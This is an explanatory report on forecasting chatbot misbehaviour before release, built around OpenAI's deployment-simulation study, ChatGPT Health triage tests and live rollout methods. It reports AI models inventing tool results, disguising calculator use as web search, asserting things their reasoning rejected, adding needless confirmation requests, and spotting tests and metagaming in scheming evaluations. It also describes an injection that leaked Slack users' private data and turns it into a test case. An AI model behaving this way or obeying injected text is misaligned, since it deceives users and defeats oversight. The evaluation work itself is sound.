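The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for either.

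They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded both the simulated and the real replies, so an accurate forecast means that this grader flagged about the same share of replies before and after launch. Any fault it can't recognise would be missing from both figures.

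The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts if a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine categories of harmful content across three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%).

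Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the test could not indicate the direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right on nine out of ten changes and Challenging Prompts on seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, little better than chance.

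The simulation also predicts how common each fault will be. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a rate counts the same whether it starts at 5 or 500 per 100,000. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Some faults are always far more common than others, so copying the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation, as would a method that always predicted half the true rate.

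OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
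| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting information as true after reasoning that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, the simulation predicted large changes well. In the last two, it predicted a fall and the rate rose.

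### Why a forecast of no change is hard to beat

A team can also forecast without a simulation, by assuming that the new version will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. Williams and colleagues had predicted a lower average error, but the result did not support this (p = 0.66).

They offer two explanations: GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favors a forecast of no change, and the simulation had a consistent bias that mattered most when the true rate hardly moved. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed by less.

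The average also depends heavily on a few categories. Without the false information category, in the fourth row of the table, the simulation would have had a lower error than the forecast of no change by the researchers' measure. Their registered forecasts had mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of no change look worse than it was. They corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

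Predictions have a better record on large changes, but a team can't use this directly because it doesn't know before launch which rates will change. For a minor update, the department might start from the chatbot's current live error rate and use a simulation to look for signs of a large change. The largest error in OpenAI's study shows why it should investigate such a sign before relying on it.

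### The largest miss

With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on real users' conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and users were the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference in the rate had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to older conversations with GPT-5.2, which isolated the effect of using out-of-date messages.

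| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|
| Replies to its own users' messages: simulated against live | Faults in the simulation |
| Simulated replies: GPT-5.2 users' messages against GPT-5.4 users' messages | Changes in what users ask |
| Simulated replies to GPT-5.2 users' messages against live replies | The full error of the forecast |

Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this.

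The department could apply the first comparison to its own tests by having the current chatbot answer 500 recent questions again in the test environment, then grading both the live answers and the test answers. If 8% of the live answers are wrong but only 3% of the test answers are, the test environment differs from the live one in a way that affects accuracy. The team should find that difference before it tests the next version.

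OpenAI's usual tests missed calculator hacking, as they had missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. According to Williams and colleagues, the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers ran the audit afterwards and the fault was fairly common.

### When the product can act

Replaying conversations is harder if the product can edit files or send messages. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased version acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

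To solve this, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. It tested this approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by its staff, giving the imitating model the original session, a copy of the program as it was at the time, records of other tool calls and read-only access to some services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked the extra information and 49.5% when it had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

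The imitator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same weaknesses. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at close to the real rates.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better in tests than it would with users. Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 makes this distinction by showing it complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or real use. A separate monitor checked the model's written reasoning for signs of metagaming, which means thinking about how someone would judge or oversee it.

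| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench programming tasks | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Tests that tempt the model to cheat | 100% | 76% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

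The first column shows what the model could work out when asked, but not whether it noticed this during the task. The second column is closer to the real concern. A monitor judged that this kind of reasoning influenced the model's decisions far more in the tests for scheming and cheating than in real use. The study doesn't measure how much better the model behaved as a result.

A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it would after release. For a product team, this is probably least of a problem in tests of factual accuracy, because a model that lacks this year's payment rate can't produce it by being careful. It matters more in tests of whether a product will mislead users or break its rules. Using real messages and the product's normal instructions removes many of the clues that the model is being tested.

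### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Because few outsiders can see a company's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection. People had agreed to share these chats in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The average error was 1.75 times with recent private data and 2.44 times with WildChat. Simulations based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't read a model's full private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, although that difference could be due to chance.

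An outside tester could use this method to get a rough idea of which faults are common in a general-purpose chatbot. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models especially well because its conversations came from ChatGPT users. WildChat would be much less useful for testing a benefits chatbot, since few of its users were asking about benefits.

### What replayed conversations can't reveal

Very rare harms are unlikely to appear in a simulation. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. Red-teaming is still necessary for failures like these.

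Past conversations also leave out people who haven't used the chatbot yet, such as those who find typing difficult and may start using it if the department adds voice input. Existing users may bring harder problems to a better product. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how someone would respond to the new model's answer. However, the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

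A new product has no past conversations to test with. The department could use letters and telephone records, but people explain things differently to an adviser than to a chatbot. Conversations from a small trial would be better material, and the team could replay them with later versions.

Forecasts also go out of date. In the earlier GPT-5 releases, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week within one model than between successive models. Changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. Panellists in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) warned of similar drift in products already in use and discussed the need to keep evaluating models after launch. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports similar advice from technology leaders.

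### Independent tests of ChatGPT Health

Outside testers can check a released product without access to its developer's data. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of whether it recommended the right level of care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases covering 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses.

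ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) and impending respiratory failure. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were almost 12 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. Messages offering help in a crisis appeared less often when a suicidal patient described a specific method than when they didn't.

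The test found no significant effect of the patient's race or sex, but the margins of error were wide enough to include differences that would matter medically. The 960 responses also provide less information than 960 separate cases would, because they come from variations on 60 cases.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some of the measured failure may come from how the researchers asked the questions. It describes an experiment with 17 scenarios. In one condition, models received exam-style instructions and had to choose from fixed options. In the other, they received messages written as a patient might write them and could answer freely. Two other models then sorted the free answers into the same four levels of urgency, and agreed 94.7% of the time.

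The objection is reasonable, because a fixed choice prevents a chatbot from asking a question or explaining when to go to hospital. But this experiment didn't include ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available where the researchers were, so it can't show how often that product fails. Messages that researchers write in the style of patients may also be more complete than those from real patients. In the British experiment with 1,298 people, some participants left out important symptoms.

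A separate study compared three general-purpose chatbots on questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports these results:

| Chatbot | Acceptable advice, all responses | Acceptable advice, high-risk responses | High-risk responses that weren't urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 84.0% | 4 of 50 (8%) |
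| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 72.0% | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 62.0% | 11 of 50 (22%) |

All three did worse on the high-risk questions than overall. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is much lower than ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the products and questions were different, so this doesn't show that one is safer or that OpenAI has fixed the problem. The 8% also comes from only 50 responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

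It is hard to say whether results like these contradict OpenAI's own, because a model could score well on average on HealthBench and still direct some people with emergencies to the wrong place. A proper check would require a developer to publish a more specific prediction before launch, such as the share of emergencies its product will recognise. Outsiders could then test the released product on new cases of the same kind.

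### Surveys of failures after testing

Several surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat asked organisations about failures that their tests had missed. In the October 2026 survey, 42% of respondents who test AI before release said that their tests had missed failures, and about half of those failures reached customers (Kota, 2026, *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*).

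Earlier surveys in the series gave higher figures. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published in July, covered 157 organisations. Half had released an AI feature in the past year that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live use. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported a failure that affected customers (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

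The August survey had 140 respondents. VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part, so the results may not represent companies in general. People who have had a failure may also be more willing to answer questions about one. Each survey had a different group of respondents, and the changes from month to month could reflect who answered and how the question was worded as much as any real change in how often tests miss faults.

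None of these percentages is a failure rate for products. A company that releases 20 features in a year, each with a 3% chance of failing a customer, has a 46% chance of at least one failure. The surveys also don't show how serious the failures were or how many faults the tests caught. They are good evidence that passing a test doesn't guarantee success with customers, but they can't show which testing methods best predict that success.

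Some organisations seem to have become more cautious. Among those using autonomous agents, the share that let some changes go live on automated test results alone, or were building systems to allow it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Plumb notes that the survey can't show why.

### Shadow running, limited releases and A/B tests

A team can also collect evidence from live use before everyone gets the new version. The three main methods answer different questions.

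| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The new version answers live questions, but users see only the old version's answers | Whether it copes with today's questions and live systems | How people react to its answers |
| Limited release | A small share of users get the new version | Faults in real use | Whether the new version caused a change, if its users differ from the rest |
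| A/B test | A random share of users get the new version, and the team compares them with the rest | Whether the new version changes what people do | Harms that the team doesn't measure |

Shadow running is similar to Deployment Simulation but uses current questions instead of old ones. The team has to stop the new version from taking actions, or a refund assistant might pay someone twice. Shadow running works best for the first question in a conversation, because the user's later messages respond to the old version's answers, which the new version might never have given.

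A limited release, sometimes called a canary release, reduces the number of people a fault can affect. Suppose the benefits chatbot receives 10,000 questions a day, a serious fault affects one answer in 1,000, and the department takes two days to notice it and withdraw the new version. A full launch would give about 20 people a seriously wrong answer, compared with about one person if the release were limited to 5% of users.

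However, a small release also takes longer to reveal the fault. Those users would ask 1,000 questions in two days, with a 37% chance that none of the answers would have the fault. The department would need about 3,000 questions, or six days, for a 95% chance that the fault would appear at least once. Someone also has to recognise it, and a claimant who wrongly believes they aren't eligible may never complain. The online guide *Agent Testing & Evaluations* recommends testing complete tasks during a canary release, then continuing to score a sample of real interactions.

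The department could use an A/B test to measure results outside the conversation, such as the share of people in each group who go on to submit a complete claim. If the new version raised that share from 60% to 63%, the department would need about 4,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should randomly assign people, not individual questions, to versions so that nobody switches partway through a claim. The choice of measure matters as much here as in any other test. For example, users' approval in an A/B test helped persuade OpenAI to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

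### Is it fair to test on users?

Limited releases and A/B tests expose people to undiscovered faults. Someone who asks about a benefit may not know that they are using a trial version, and withdrawing it quickly doesn't help a person who has already acted on a wrong answer. These are good reasons not to replace testing before release with live trials.

Every launch exposes users to undiscovered faults, and launching to everyone at once exposes more users. A team can reduce the risk by starting with shadow running, then inviting volunteers who know that the product is on trial. It can also exclude decisions that are hard to reverse, or have staff check answers before users see them. Volunteers may be more confident with technology than other users, so a successful trial with them doesn't show that the product works for everyone. The team would still need to widen the release gradually and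 look at results for each group.

### How a live failure becomes a test case

Kota describes a fault in the AI assistant of Slack, a workplace messaging service. Researchers at PromptArmor showed in a controlled demonstration that text in a public channel could cause the assistant to put a user's private information into a link. Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' data.

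Kota recommends turning a failure like this into a harmless test that the team can repeat. Here is what such a record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting data | An instruction in a public document, and an invented secret in a private one |
| User | A test account with permission to read the private document |
| Trigger | A question likely to make the assistant find both documents |
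| Expected behaviour | The assistant doesn't treat the public text as permission to use the private text |
| Evidence of failure | The secret appears in an answer, a link or a request to another tool |
| Severity | High |
| Versions | The model, instructions, search system and privacy policy in use |
| Owner | The person responsible for the repair |
| Run again after | A change to the model, the search index, access rules or how the product displays links |

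If the benefits chatbot gave a wrong answer, the team would repeat the conversation to see how often the fault occurs, trace the cause, remove personal details and have an adviser write the verified answer. The team should check that the faulty version fails the new test case, and keep a few variations hidden from the developers to see whether the repair works for more than one wording.

Splunk's *How to Build an Agent Evaluation Framework for Production AI* similarly recommends building a regression set from failures in live use. Such a set is good for checking that old faults haven't returned, but it is a poor guide to how often a new version will fail, as are OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. The department should therefore also keep a random sample of recent questions and use it to estimate how many claimants will get a wrong answer.
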